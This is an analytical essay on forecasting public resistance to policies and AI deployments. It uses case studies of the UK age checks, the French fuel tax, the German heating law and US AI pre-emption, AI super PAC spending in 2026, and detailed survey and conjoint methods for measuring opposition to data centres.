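Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required websites that carry pornography or certain other material harmful to children to check that their users are adults, for example by scanning a face or an identity document. YouGov and Ipsos polls around that date found about 70% support. Ipsos also found that many people doubted the checks would work and did not want to share their own identity documents.

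A petition to repeal the Act soon passed 500,000 signatures, five times the number at which Parliament considers a debate. Many people also turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. One provider, Proton VPN, reported that hourly sign-ups rose by more than 1,400% when the checks began. Ministers said within days that they would not repeal the Act, and the checks stayed in place.

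On the checklist, users had a motive, because they were losing privacy, but their means were weak. Visitors to pornography sites have no association to speak for them, and few people want to campaign under their own name for easier access. Users also had few allies. A Conservative government had passed the Act and a Labour government was enforcing it, so only smaller parties such as Reform UK, which promised repeal, had much to gain from the issue.

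The petition is consistent with the polls, since half a million signatures is roughly 1% of British adults and far more than 1% opposed the checks. The VPN figures are harder to interpret. Using a VPN gets around the rule without putting pressure on the government, so it doesn't count as backlash under the definition used here. VPNs may even have reduced the backlash, since people who could avoid the checks in two minutes had less reason to fight them.

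### The French fuel tax

France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 and raised it every year. The rise due in January 2019, together with an extra increase for diesel, would have added about six cents to a litre of diesel and three to a litre of petrol. A petition against high fuel prices began in May 2018 and spread widely that autumn. On 17 November about 280,000 people blocked roads and roundabouts in the yellow safety vests that French drivers must carry. Polls that month found that roughly seven in ten people supported the protesters. The government suspended the rise on 4 December and cancelled it the next day.

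Drivers in rural areas and small towns had an obvious motive to resist, since many had no other way to get to work. They had no formal organisation, but they managed to organise through Facebook groups and at roundabouts. Opposition parties on both the left and the right supported them.

A forecaster would still have struggled with the timing. The government had scheduled five rises between 2015 and 2019, and protesters stopped only the last, a base rate of one in five. The earlier rises hurt much the same people, who had the same means of organising. Cheap oil had hidden some of those rises from drivers, but in 2018 the tax and the oil price went up together. It is therefore better to ask the first question on the checklist about the total price at the pump than about the tax alone.

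*Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (Douenne and Fabre, 2022) reports an early 2019 survey that asked about 3,000 French adults about a carbon tax whose revenue the government would return to every adult in equal payments of about €110 a year. The paper estimates that around 70% of households would gain financially, but only 14% of respondents expected to. Respondents also wrongly thought that the policy would hurt the poor most, and doubted that it would help the climate. About 70% rejected it and 10% accepted it.

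The researchers then told respondents whether a household like theirs would probably gain. This changed few minds, because opponents of the tax tended to dismiss good news about it. Those who did come to believe they would gain became considerably more likely to support the policy. A forecaster therefore needs to measure the loss people expect, which a fact sheet probably won't change much.

The tax rise that the yellow vests stopped came with no payment like the one in this study, so most drivers were right to think it would cost them money. The study therefore doesn't show that the protesters were mistaken about their own interests, though it is sometimes read that way. The survey also took place after the protests, which may have made people more pessimistic about any carbon tax.

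### Germany's heating law

In February 2023 the tabloid *Bild* published a leaked draft of a German law on heating. The draft required every heating system installed from January 2024 to run on at least 65% renewable energy, which often meant a heat pump. A heat pump could cost well over €20,000 before subsidies, and the government had not yet settled the subsidies. Most people polled that spring opposed the plan. Many feared having to rip out a working boiler, although the draft let most owners keep and repair theirs.

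All three conditions held. The loss was large and concerned people's own homes, property owners had a well-funded association, and the Free Democrats, a party in the governing coalition, demanded changes to the bill. Opponents could also go to court, and in July the Federal Constitutional Court halted the final vote because members of parliament had not had enough time to study the text.

The Bundestag passed a weaker heating law in September 2023. In most existing buildings, the 65% requirement would apply only once the local authority had a heating plan, which large cities had to complete by mid-2026 and smaller places by mid-2028. The government also offered subsidies of up to 70% of the cost. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised to abolish the law. A boiler manufacturer who knew in March 2023 only that the Bundestag would pass a heating law that year would have missed nearly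 everything that mattered to its business.

### The fight over pre-emption

In the American case, by contrast, the disputed decision would have removed rules through pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state or local ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. A poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposed the measure, found that voters were against it by about three to one. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

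The public played little part in opposing the provision. Forty state attorneys general signed a letter against it, and Republican governors, state legislators and child safety groups also campaigned against it. States stood to lose laws they had already passed, they had lawyers and access to senators, and the president's own party was divided. The checklist fits this case well when applied to organised officials and advocates rather than to voters.

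Supporters of pre-emption kept trying. After congressional leaders left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the draft offered audits of the leading AI developers every six months. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

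By early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a general pre-emption law, and the debate had partly shifted to what the federal government could do without one. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025 and maintains that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which makes the 2025 version very unlikely to return. A bargain like the June draft is more plausible and is better forecast as a separate question.

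| Decision | Opinion around the time | Motive | Means | Opportunity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK age checks | About 70% in favour | Yes | Weak | Weak | Stood |
| French fuel tax rise | About 70% backed the protests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cancelled |
| German heating law | Majority against | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weakened |
| US pre-emption, July 2025 | About three to one against | Yes | Yes | Yes | Removed |

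The checklist fits all four cases, but so does the simple rule that the majority gets its way, and four cases are too few to show which is the better guide. The table is also easier to fill in with hindsight. In early November 2018, many careful people would have rated the means of a group of French drivers with no leader and no office as "weak". The checklist is more useful for predicting the form resistance will take. It gives a reason to expect petitions and evasion in Britain and a fight inside the coalition in Germany, neither of which can be inferred from a national percentage.

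### Resistance from the industry

AI companies have usually resisted rules while politicians were still deciding on the text. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after heavy lobbying by developers and investors. Colorado's legislature postponed its AI act from February to June 2026 under pressure from technology companies. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for the largest developers, in December 2025 after negotiations that cut the maximum fines. None of these changes required public protest, and most residents probably never heard of them.

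In 2026 the industry tried a more public method, election spending. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans.

That money came from rival camps. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes the two main ones. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, another AI developer. Because of that backing, its spending is poor evidence of public resistance, even though its position is closer than Leading the Future's to what most voters tell pollsters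 they want.

Their largest fight was the June primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination. Committees favouring AI safety rules spent $19 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who promised to pursue the same AI regulation. Leading the Future's spending may not have caused Bores's defeat, since Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

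The committees then largely avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The results below come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) and cover the competitive races with AI money that had a result by the morning after the vote.

| Race | AI committee and its spending | Candidate it helped | Result |
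|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million | Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Don Davis (Democrat) | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Won |
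| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | Rhett Marques (Republican) | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Won |
| Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas Senate | Mostly Alliance for a Better Future, about $2.1 million | Four Republicans | All lost |

Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group. Stan puts the South Carolina spending higher, at $4.8 million.

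Republicans lost eight of these nine contests, and both Democrats with AI money behind them won. A forecaster who knew only the candidates' parties would have predicted the results very well. The table is therefore weak evidence of how voters feel about AI or whether AI money helped or hurt, even though the winner in South Carolina had called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

Overall win rates are even less informative, because a committee can raise its rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee whose methods the AI groups copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

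Such spending may still work as a threat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the committees were partly signalling to other politicians what happens to those who lead a push for regulation. If so, the effect would be bills that legislators never introduced, which nobody has counted. The visible results were poor, since the RAISE Act remained law and Congress did not pass pre-emption. Stan reports that in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

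### How often opponents won

| Who resisted | What they resisted | Stopped | Weakened or delayed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | UK age checks, French fuel tax, German heating law | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| State officials and advocacy groups | Pre-emption in the budget and defence bills of 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| AI companies and investors | State AI laws in California, Colorado and New York | 1 | 2 | 0 |

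Public opponents got one of three rules cancelled. Industry opponents also stopped one of three, and they won concessions on the other two. These are well-known disputes, not a random sample, and even a random sample this small would give very weak base rates, because the 95% interval for one success in three runs from about 1% to 91%. The industry row also leaves out cases where companies failed to stop a rule, such as the narrower safety law that California passed in 2025 despite opposition from several companies.

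The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that American states adopted in 2025, and hardly any became nationally known disputes. If public opponents eventually reversed two of them, the rate would be 2%. A forecaster could reasonably start below 5% for the chance that public resistance reverses a typical AI rule within two years. For a rule that meets all three of Patashnik's conditions and has a majority against it, the French and German cases justify an estimate closer to 40% for a reversal or a substantial weakening. Both numbers are judgements, and the second depends on only two cases.

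## Measuring opinion with surveys

The 40% estimate for a rule that meets all three of Patashnik's conditions is also based on the assumption that a majority opposes the rule. Whether a survey finds a majority depends on the questionnaire. In spring 2026, two well-regarded American organisations asked whether people opposed a data centre in their area. One reported that 71% were opposed, and the other reported 49%.

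In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results on AI depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they sample and when they ask. A pollster working on a forecast can control most of this. The question should name the project or rule and state how far away it would be. The pollster should decide deliberately whether to offer "no opinion" as an answer, measure how strongly people feel, measure salience with a separate question, and repeat the survey. The data centre polls of 2026 show roughly how many percentage points each of these choices can change the result by.

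### Naming the project or rule

General questions about AI are a poor substitute for a question about the deployment itself. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a summer 2026 survey of 1,320 US citizens that included both kinds of question. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. Yet 64% of the non-users and 60% of the heaviest users opposed new data centres in their area, so a developer would have avoided little opposition by choosing a town where people used AI heavily.

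Questions about policy can mislead in the same way. Stockton University's *AI and Data Centers* (2026) reports an April survey of 642 registered voters in New Jersey. In the survey, 56% favoured a ban on data centres in their own town and 22% opposed it. But when asked which approach the state should take, 58% chose to encourage development, most of them "with strict regulations", and 35% chose to discourage it altogether. Opponents and developers could each accurately quote the survey to support their side. The question about a town ban is the better guide to a zoning dispute, because a council could actually enact one.

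Pollsters asking about a rule should also tell people what it would require of them. About 70% of people in Britain supported age checks for websites, but many did not want to hand over their own identity documents, and only a question about the documents would have revealed that.

Some changes in wording have only a small effect on survey answers. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports on two versions of a question put to registered voters in April. One version said that data centres power technologies such as AI, and the other said only that they store information and process data. National opposition was 55% with the mention of AI and 51% without it. Opposition to a data centre in the respondent's local area was almost the same in both versions, perhaps because most people already associated data centres with AI.

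### Stating the distance

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports an October 2026 Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. A forecaster who saw only the answers about the whole country would have underestimated local opposition.

A second New Jersey survey, Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh the* (2026), was conducted a few weeks earlier and found that 62% of adults opposed a data centre in the state, 64% opposed one in a neighbouring county and 72% opposed one in their own town. Opposition at each distance was 7 to 10 points higher than in the first survey, but the increase from "the state" to "your town" was similar, at 10 points in this survey and 13 in the first. A forecaster who has only a statewide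 figure could reasonably add about 10 points to estimate opposition in a typical town, at least in New Jersey.

"Your area" is still vague, and someone in a large county might take it to include a site 30 miles away. Some pollsters therefore specify a distance. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 63% did not want a data centre within 10 miles of their home. In the same month, 50% opposed one within three miles, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). If only distance mattered, more people should have objected to the closer site. Other differences between the questionnaires or samples must have outweighed the effect of distance, so comparing different pollsters' results is not a reliable way to measure that effect. One pollster has to ask the same people about each distance, or ask random halves of one sample about different distances.

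Respondents to these national surveys are also mostly judging an imagined project. Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI companies, found that only a small fraction of data centre opponents lived near one, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). A company with a real site can learn more by naming it in a survey and using respondents' addresses to calculate how far away they live. It can then see whether opposition fades after two miles or after 20.

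### Offering or withholding "no opinion"

The spring surveys that reported 71% and 49% differed most visibly in their answer options. Gallup (2026) phoned about 1,000 adults at randomly generated numbers between 2 and 18 March. Interviewers asked whether people would "strongly favor, somewhat favor, somewhat oppose, or strongly oppose" building a data centre in their area to support AI. They read out no neutral answer, and only 3% of people had no opinion. In total, 71% were opposed and 27% were in favour.

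The Annenberg Public Policy Center ran a survey in February and March that included the option of neither supporting nor opposing new data centres. It found 49% opposed and 21% in favour, leaving about 30% who took no side.

The difference in answer options probably accounts for most of the 22-point gap. If Annenberg's respondents had faced Gallup's four answers and 3% had still declined to choose, the other 27% who took no side would have had to pick one. If they had divided in the same proportions as everyone else, with 70% opposed, total opposition would have been about 68%, which would explain 19 of the 22 points. If they had divided evenly, it would have been about 62%, which would explain 13 or 14 points. The true figure could lie outside that range, since people who choose a neutral answer may lean either way.

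Other differences could explain the rest. Gallup interviewed adults by phone, while Annenberg's contractor, SSRS, surveys adult citizens mainly online. Gallup had also asked earlier in the interview how much people worried about environmental problems, including the impact of AI data centres. That may have made them think about water and electricity before they were asked about their own area. Gallup's sampling error alone is about four points. A split-sample experiment, which offers the neutral answer to only a random half of one sample, would measure the effect of the options directly.

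The wording of a neutral answer matters too. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, surveyed more than 3,200 adults in June and offered "no opinion" as an answer. Roughly 17% had no opinion, and 65% opposed a data centre in their local area. In Annenberg's summer survey, 25% chose "neither". Someone who sees good and bad in a project can honestly say they neither support nor oppose it, but it would be odd for them to say they had no opinion.

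Once a measure has qualified for a referendum, Gallup's four answers are closer to what voters will face, because the ballot doesn't offer "neither". Before that, a survey with a neutral answer is more useful because it shows how many people a campaign could still win over. To compare the two kinds of survey, a forecaster can calculate the share opposed among people who took a side. In spring that share was 72% for Gallup and 70% for Annenberg.

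### Measuring intensity

A total for "oppose" combines people who might physically block construction with people who would slightly prefer another use for the land. In Gallup's survey, opponents outnumbered supporters by less than three to one, but strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by about seven to one (48% to 7%).

In the same interviews, 53% of respondents opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, including 34% who were strongly opposed, but 18% were strongly in favour. A company proposing a nuclear plant could therefore expect some residents to speak for it at a public hearing, while a company proposing a data centre will struggle to find any, and councillors will probably notice the lack of support.

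Distance also affects strong opposition more than total opposition. In the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll, strong opposition rose from 39% for a data centre somewhere in the state to 54% for one in the respondent's own town. Total opposition rose by only 10 points, because some of the 15-point rise in strong opposition came from people who were already mildly opposed. The 54% figure is more useful for forecasting whether residents will organise, but it still overstates how many will act, since telling an interviewer that you are strongly opposed takes no effort.

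### Measuring salience separately

Salience needs its own question, and small changes to that question can move the answer even more than a neutral option does.

The best evidence comes from a split-sample experiment by TrueDot, a polling company, which surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October 2026. OpenAI paid for the survey. According to Lundry, TrueDot asked one random half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that half, 33% said that data centres had influenced their vote.

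With nearly 1,000 people in each half, chance could account for only about four of the 24 points. OpenAI, the sponsor, needs data centres and would presumably prefer the lower figure, but its interest can't explain the difference between the halves because people were assigned to them at random. The direct question implies that data centres had some influence, and many people go along with that. The two-step question makes "no" an easy answer, perhaps too easy for people who want to finish the survey quickly. The true figure could lie between the two. For a forecast, 33% is the safer number because it leaves out at least some of the people who were only being agreeable.

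Surveys around Election Day asked about the issue in other ways. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, very close to TrueDot's result from the direct question. But most voters in that poll also gave these ratings to other issues: 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement. On average, voters rated nearly four of these five issues this highly. The AP Voter Poll found that about one in four called AI data centres "crucial", close to the 23% who chose that word in NBC's poll.

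The figures were much lower when people had to choose between issues. Only 3% of TrueDot's respondents named data centres as the most important issue in their vote, ranking them 14th out of 15. In the Cygnal survey that Buchanan described, AI came last at 1%. Even so, Mills reports that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Apparently, voters who did not base their choice on AI would still welcome tougher rules.

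| Survey | What respondents had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, first half | Say how much data centres influenced their vote | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| NBC exit poll | Rate AI and data centres as a factor | 56% "crucial" or "major" |
| TrueDot, second half | Say whether data centres influenced their vote, then how much | 33% influenced |
| AP Voter Poll | Rate AI data centres as a factor | About 25% "crucial" |
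| TrueDot, whole sample | Pick the most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal | Say what drove their vote | 1% |

The choice between these measures can reverse a forecast. On the stricter reading of its charter, Trenton, Ohio, with 8,197 registered voters, required 820 signatures for a petition. At national rates, a petition would get about 2,000 signatures if everyone who called data centres "crucial" signed, but about 250 if only those who put the issue first did. The share who call an issue crucial is the better starting point for forecasting a petition, because signing takes a few minutes and does not require anyone to give up another issue. For a contest between candidates, the share who rank it first is a better starting point.

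An issue's salience can also grow while remaining low. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), prepared with the climate coalition America Is All In, used a "maxdiff" experiment, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least important items from short lists. AI came 30th out of 40 issues in March 2026 but was rising faster than any other. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, more than double the share in December but still far behind the cost of living and jobs.

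### Repeating the survey

Opinion on local data centres changed so quickly in 2026 that an accurate survey could be badly out of date within a few months. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's series, opposition rose from 49% in the spring to 61% in the survey that ended on 19 July, while support fell from 21% to 14%. A company that tracked only general attitudes to AI would have missed this shift, because over the same months there was no significant change in the share of people who expected AI to be bad for the country, or in the 68% who said that government had done too little to regulate it.

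Opposition rose at a similar rate in other survey series. Change Research found that opposition to data centres in the respondent's local area was 26% in March 2025, 52% that December and 65% in April 2026. In Politico's series, opposition to a data centre within three miles of home rose from 28% in January 2026 to 50% in October. Common Dreams, a news site, reports that surveys by Embold Research for Heatmap Pro found 42% opposed in the summer of 2025 and 75% a year later. These are increases of between two and a half and a little over three points a month. During this period, a three-month-old survey would typically have understated opposition by about eight or nine points, twice the usual margin of error.

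That pace can't last, because opposition can't exceed 100% and the remaining people are harder to persuade. But the latest figures don't clearly show whether it has slowed. The figure in Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published on 23 November, is well below the 75% that Embold found in August, but the two companies ask different questions. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) shows that the company's June question began with a statement that the industry was building "massive data centers needed to meet the demand" from AI. "Massive" might put people off, though "needed" might reassure them. Only another survey by the same company, with the same wording, can show whether opinion has changed.

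Where that is impossible, the share of opponents among people who take a side is at least a rough guide. The table shows this share for national surveys from 2026, including a May survey by the Napolitan News Service (2026) that described the basic functions of a data centre to voters before asking for their view.

| Survey | Month in 2026 | Opposed | In favour | Opposed, among those who took a side |
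|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | February–March | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup | March | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Change Research | April | 65% | about 26% | 72% |
| Napolitan | May | 40% | 49% | 45% |
| National Security Institute | June | 65% | about 18% | 78% |
| Annenberg | June–July | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| CNBC | October | 63% | 13% | 83% |

With the Napolitan survey excluded, the figures in the last column rise fairly steadily, from just over 70% in the spring to about 80% in the summer. The "Opposed" column shows no such trend, and someone reading it might think opposition had peaked in March.

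### Weakly held opinions

The Napolitan result probably doesn't show that people stop objecting to data centres once they know what one does. One of Change Research's two versions also gave a plain description, and local opposition was still 65%. The strength of respondents' opinions may better explain the result. Only 38% of Napolitan's respondents held a strong view in either direction, compared with 55% of Gallup's. Napolitan's sample or the rest of its questionnaire seems to have produced milder opinions, which are easier to shift in either direction.

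Many people answer survey questions about things they have barely thought about. In Stockton University's April survey, 44% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the growth of AI data centres in New Jersey, but only 21% said they were unsure about a ban in their town. In June, CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) also found that few people claimed to know a lot about data centres. Some answers in such surveys are guesses made on the spot, which political scientists call non-attitudes.

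Weak opinions are a problem for forecasters because people can abandon them once a campaign begins. In March 2025, 51% of Change Research's respondents supported data centres in their local area, but most had heard little or nothing about any being built there. By April 2026, support had fallen to about a quarter. Developers could not safely have relied on the 2025 majority because those supporters had not yet formed a view.

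A pollster can test for weak opinions in two ways. The first is to give a random half of the sample a short argument from each side before the question, then compare their answers with those of the other half. The second is to interview the same people again a few weeks later, which can detect changes that polling two separate samples would miss. If 10% of respondents switch from support to opposition and another 10% switch the other way, a fifth have changed their minds but the totals stay the same.

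### Bogus respondents

Many online surveys are "opt-in", meaning that people volunteer to take them, usually for a small reward, and the pollster does not select them at random from the population. Some volunteers click through without reading, and some lie about who they are to qualify. Language models can now fill in questionnaires with plausible and consistent answers, so checks that catch careless humans may miss these answers.

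Pew Research Center (2026) compared ways of removing bogus cases from an opt-in survey of 11,114 respondents. It judged each method by whether the remaining respondents still said yes regardless of the question, gave poor open-ended answers, or were swayed by the order of the options. A forecaster can look for the same problems in any dataset. Another check is to ask about something fictional. When Caltech (2026) asked registered voters in March 2026 which technology companies they had heard of, it included a made-up one called Moros. Voters aged 18 to 30 were about three points more likely than those over 65 to say they had heard of it. The gap for DeepSeek, a real AI company, was 29 points, so false claims can explain only a little of that gap.

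Bogus answers distort estimates of rare behaviour much more than estimates of common opinions. Suppose 5% of a sample says yes to everything. If 60% of the genuine respondents oppose a project, 62% of the sample will answer yes to "Do you oppose it?", and the error hardly matters. If 2% of the genuine respondents have been to a meeting about the project, 7% of the sample will say they have, more than three times the true figure. Forecasters of backlash care a great deal about these small, active groups, so they have more reason than most to avoid opt-in samples.

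### Five questions to ask before a deployment

The questions below are for a proposed data centre, but a pollster could adapt them to a robotaxi service by replacing the site with the streets the service would use. For a rule, the third question should state what the rule would require of the respondent. An online panel may have only a handful of members in a small town, so it is better to draw names from the voter list and contact people by phone and text message, as Stockton University did. About 400 interviews give a margin of error of roughly five percentage points.

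The order matters because the first question only works if nobody has mentioned the project yet. The last question is about what people have done. Dreksler and colleagues found that the vast majority of survey questions on AI measure beliefs, which do not translate directly into actions. The pollster should repeat all five questions with identical wording every two or three months, and just before any public decision.

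1. "What is the most important issue facing [town] today?" The interviewer records the person's own words and offers no list.
2. "Before today, how much had you heard about [company]'s plan to build a data centre at [site], about [number] miles from your home?" The answers are a lot, some, a little and nothing at all.
3. "Do you support or oppose this plan, or do you not know enough to say?" Anyone who takes a side then says whether they feel strongly or only somewhat that way. A random half of the sample hears "oppose or support".
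4. "Will candidates' positions on this plan affect your vote in the next local election?" Only people who say yes go on to say how much.
5. "In the past three months, have you signed a petition about this plan, gone to a meeting about it or contacted an official about it?" The interviewer asks about each action separately and adds one that nobody can have taken, such as attending a hearing that never took place.

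## Comparing designs with survey experiments

A poll can show how many residents oppose a plan, but it is a poor way to find out which part they object to. Two surveys of 1,000 Americans suggest different answers. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 59% said higher energy or water prices would be on their mind if a data centre were proposed nearby, and 50% said the same of harm to the environment. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a Harvard and MIT poll that asked people about four kinds of facility. The researchers then worked out which concerns went together with low support. Worries about the community's quality of life counted twice as much as electricity prices, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026).

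A developer who trusted Verasight's figures would promise to protect residents' bills, while one who trusted the Harvard and MIT analysis might spend the money on reducing noise and traffic. Either could be wrong, because people don't always know their own reasons, and someone who already dislikes data centres may tell a pollster that one would both ruin the town and raise prices. An experiment avoids both problems because the researcher randomly varies one feature of the proposal and checks whether support changes with it.

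### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Suppose a city wants to know which robotaxi rules its residents would accept. It picks three features with two versions each, which makes eight possible rules, and a computer draws two for a respondent to compare.

| Feature | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces the rule | City | State |
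| Robotaxis at night | Banned | Allowed |
| Surcharge per ride | $1 | None |

The respondent picks A or B and then sees another pair. Five choices might look like this:

| Pair | Rule A | Rule B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | City, night ban, $1 | State, no ban, no surcharge | B |
| 2 | City, no ban, no surcharge | State, night ban, no surcharge | A |
| 3 | State, night ban, $1 | City, no ban, no surcharge | B |
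| 4 | State, no ban, $1 | City, night ban, $1 | A |
| 5 | City, no ban, $1 | State, night ban, no surcharge | A |

The marginal mean of a feature is the share of rules with that feature that people chose. Five of the ten rules above had no surcharge (one each in pairs 1, 3 and 5, and both in pair 2). People chose three of those five, so the marginal mean for "no surcharge" is 60%. They chose two of the five rules with a $1 surcharge, so its marginal mean is 40%.

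People chose the rule without a night ban in all five pairs, so they may not have cared about the surcharge at all, even though it appears to lower support for a rule by 20 points. Real experiments deal with this by using thousands of pairs. The computer then combines the surcharge with a night ban about as often as with night service, so the influence of the ban cancels out and any remaining gap is the effect of the surcharge.

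When people must choose one rule from each pair, the marginal means for the two versions of a feature average 50%, even if everyone opposes both rules. These means therefore don't measure how much opposition there is.

A marginal mean also mixes how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it. Suppose 30% of residents always choose the rule that bans night service. The other 70% would rather have night service but care more about other features, so when two rules differ on night service, they choose the one that allows it only 60% of the time. Night service then wins 42% of those pairs (0.7 × 0.6), although 70% of residents would vote for it in a referendum on that alone. This mixture may help a forecaster judge whether a determined minority will start a petition, but a forecaster who used it to predict the referendum would pick the wrong winner.

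### Preferences for AI rules in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) used this method with 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set, they read a short passage on the benefits and risks. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

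People chose safety proposals more often than innovation proposals by 12 percentage points, or about 56% to 44%. They also favoured governments over firms and international rules over national ones, but by only about three points each.

The 12-point figure understates the preference for safety. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. To produce a 12-point gap overall, safety must have won about 60% of the remaining pairs. By the same calculation, government rules and international rules each won only about 53%. Respondents also chose the first proposal 56% of the time. Random ordering keeps this from biasing the results, but order apparently mattered about twice as much as whether a government or a company would write the rule. Many people probably don't have strong views on who should write the rules.

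The preference for safety was similar in all three domains. In the workplace, people showed no clear preference between governments and firms, and the preference for international rules was strongest for warfare. Countries differed more:

| Country | Aim | Who develops the rule | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
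| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |

These choices varied with respondents' social position but not with their left-right ideology. Those with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than other people, and favoured governments over firms more strongly. Most people who write AI rules or run AI companies belong to that group, so they may underestimate how much the public cares about safety.

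Lundgren and Tallberg's ratings give little support for their conclusion that strategies built on rapid innovation, self-regulation and national rules "may face greater public resistance". Respondents scored each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and even the less popular options averaged above the midpoint of 4. On average, people mildly supported the kinds of rule they tended not to choose. The experiment ranks designs, and people may not resist even the lowest-ranked one.

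A proposal's average rating can also hide a small group of fierce opponents, so the share of people who gave it a 1 would help a forecaster more. None of the proposals paired safety with a drawback for the respondent, such as a higher price or an identity check like those in Britain.

### Experiments on data centres

*How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, a German experiment by Heering and Voeten, did attach costs to the proposals. It varied who would run a data centre, what energy it would use and how much it would raise electricity prices. People strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and this effect was large even compared with that of a substantial price rise. Reminding people of "digital sovereignty", meaning a country's control over its own digital infrastructure, raised support only marginally. The operator's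 nationality seems to matter much more than such reminders. If an American company plans a data centre in Germany, a discount on electricity may not make up for its nationality.

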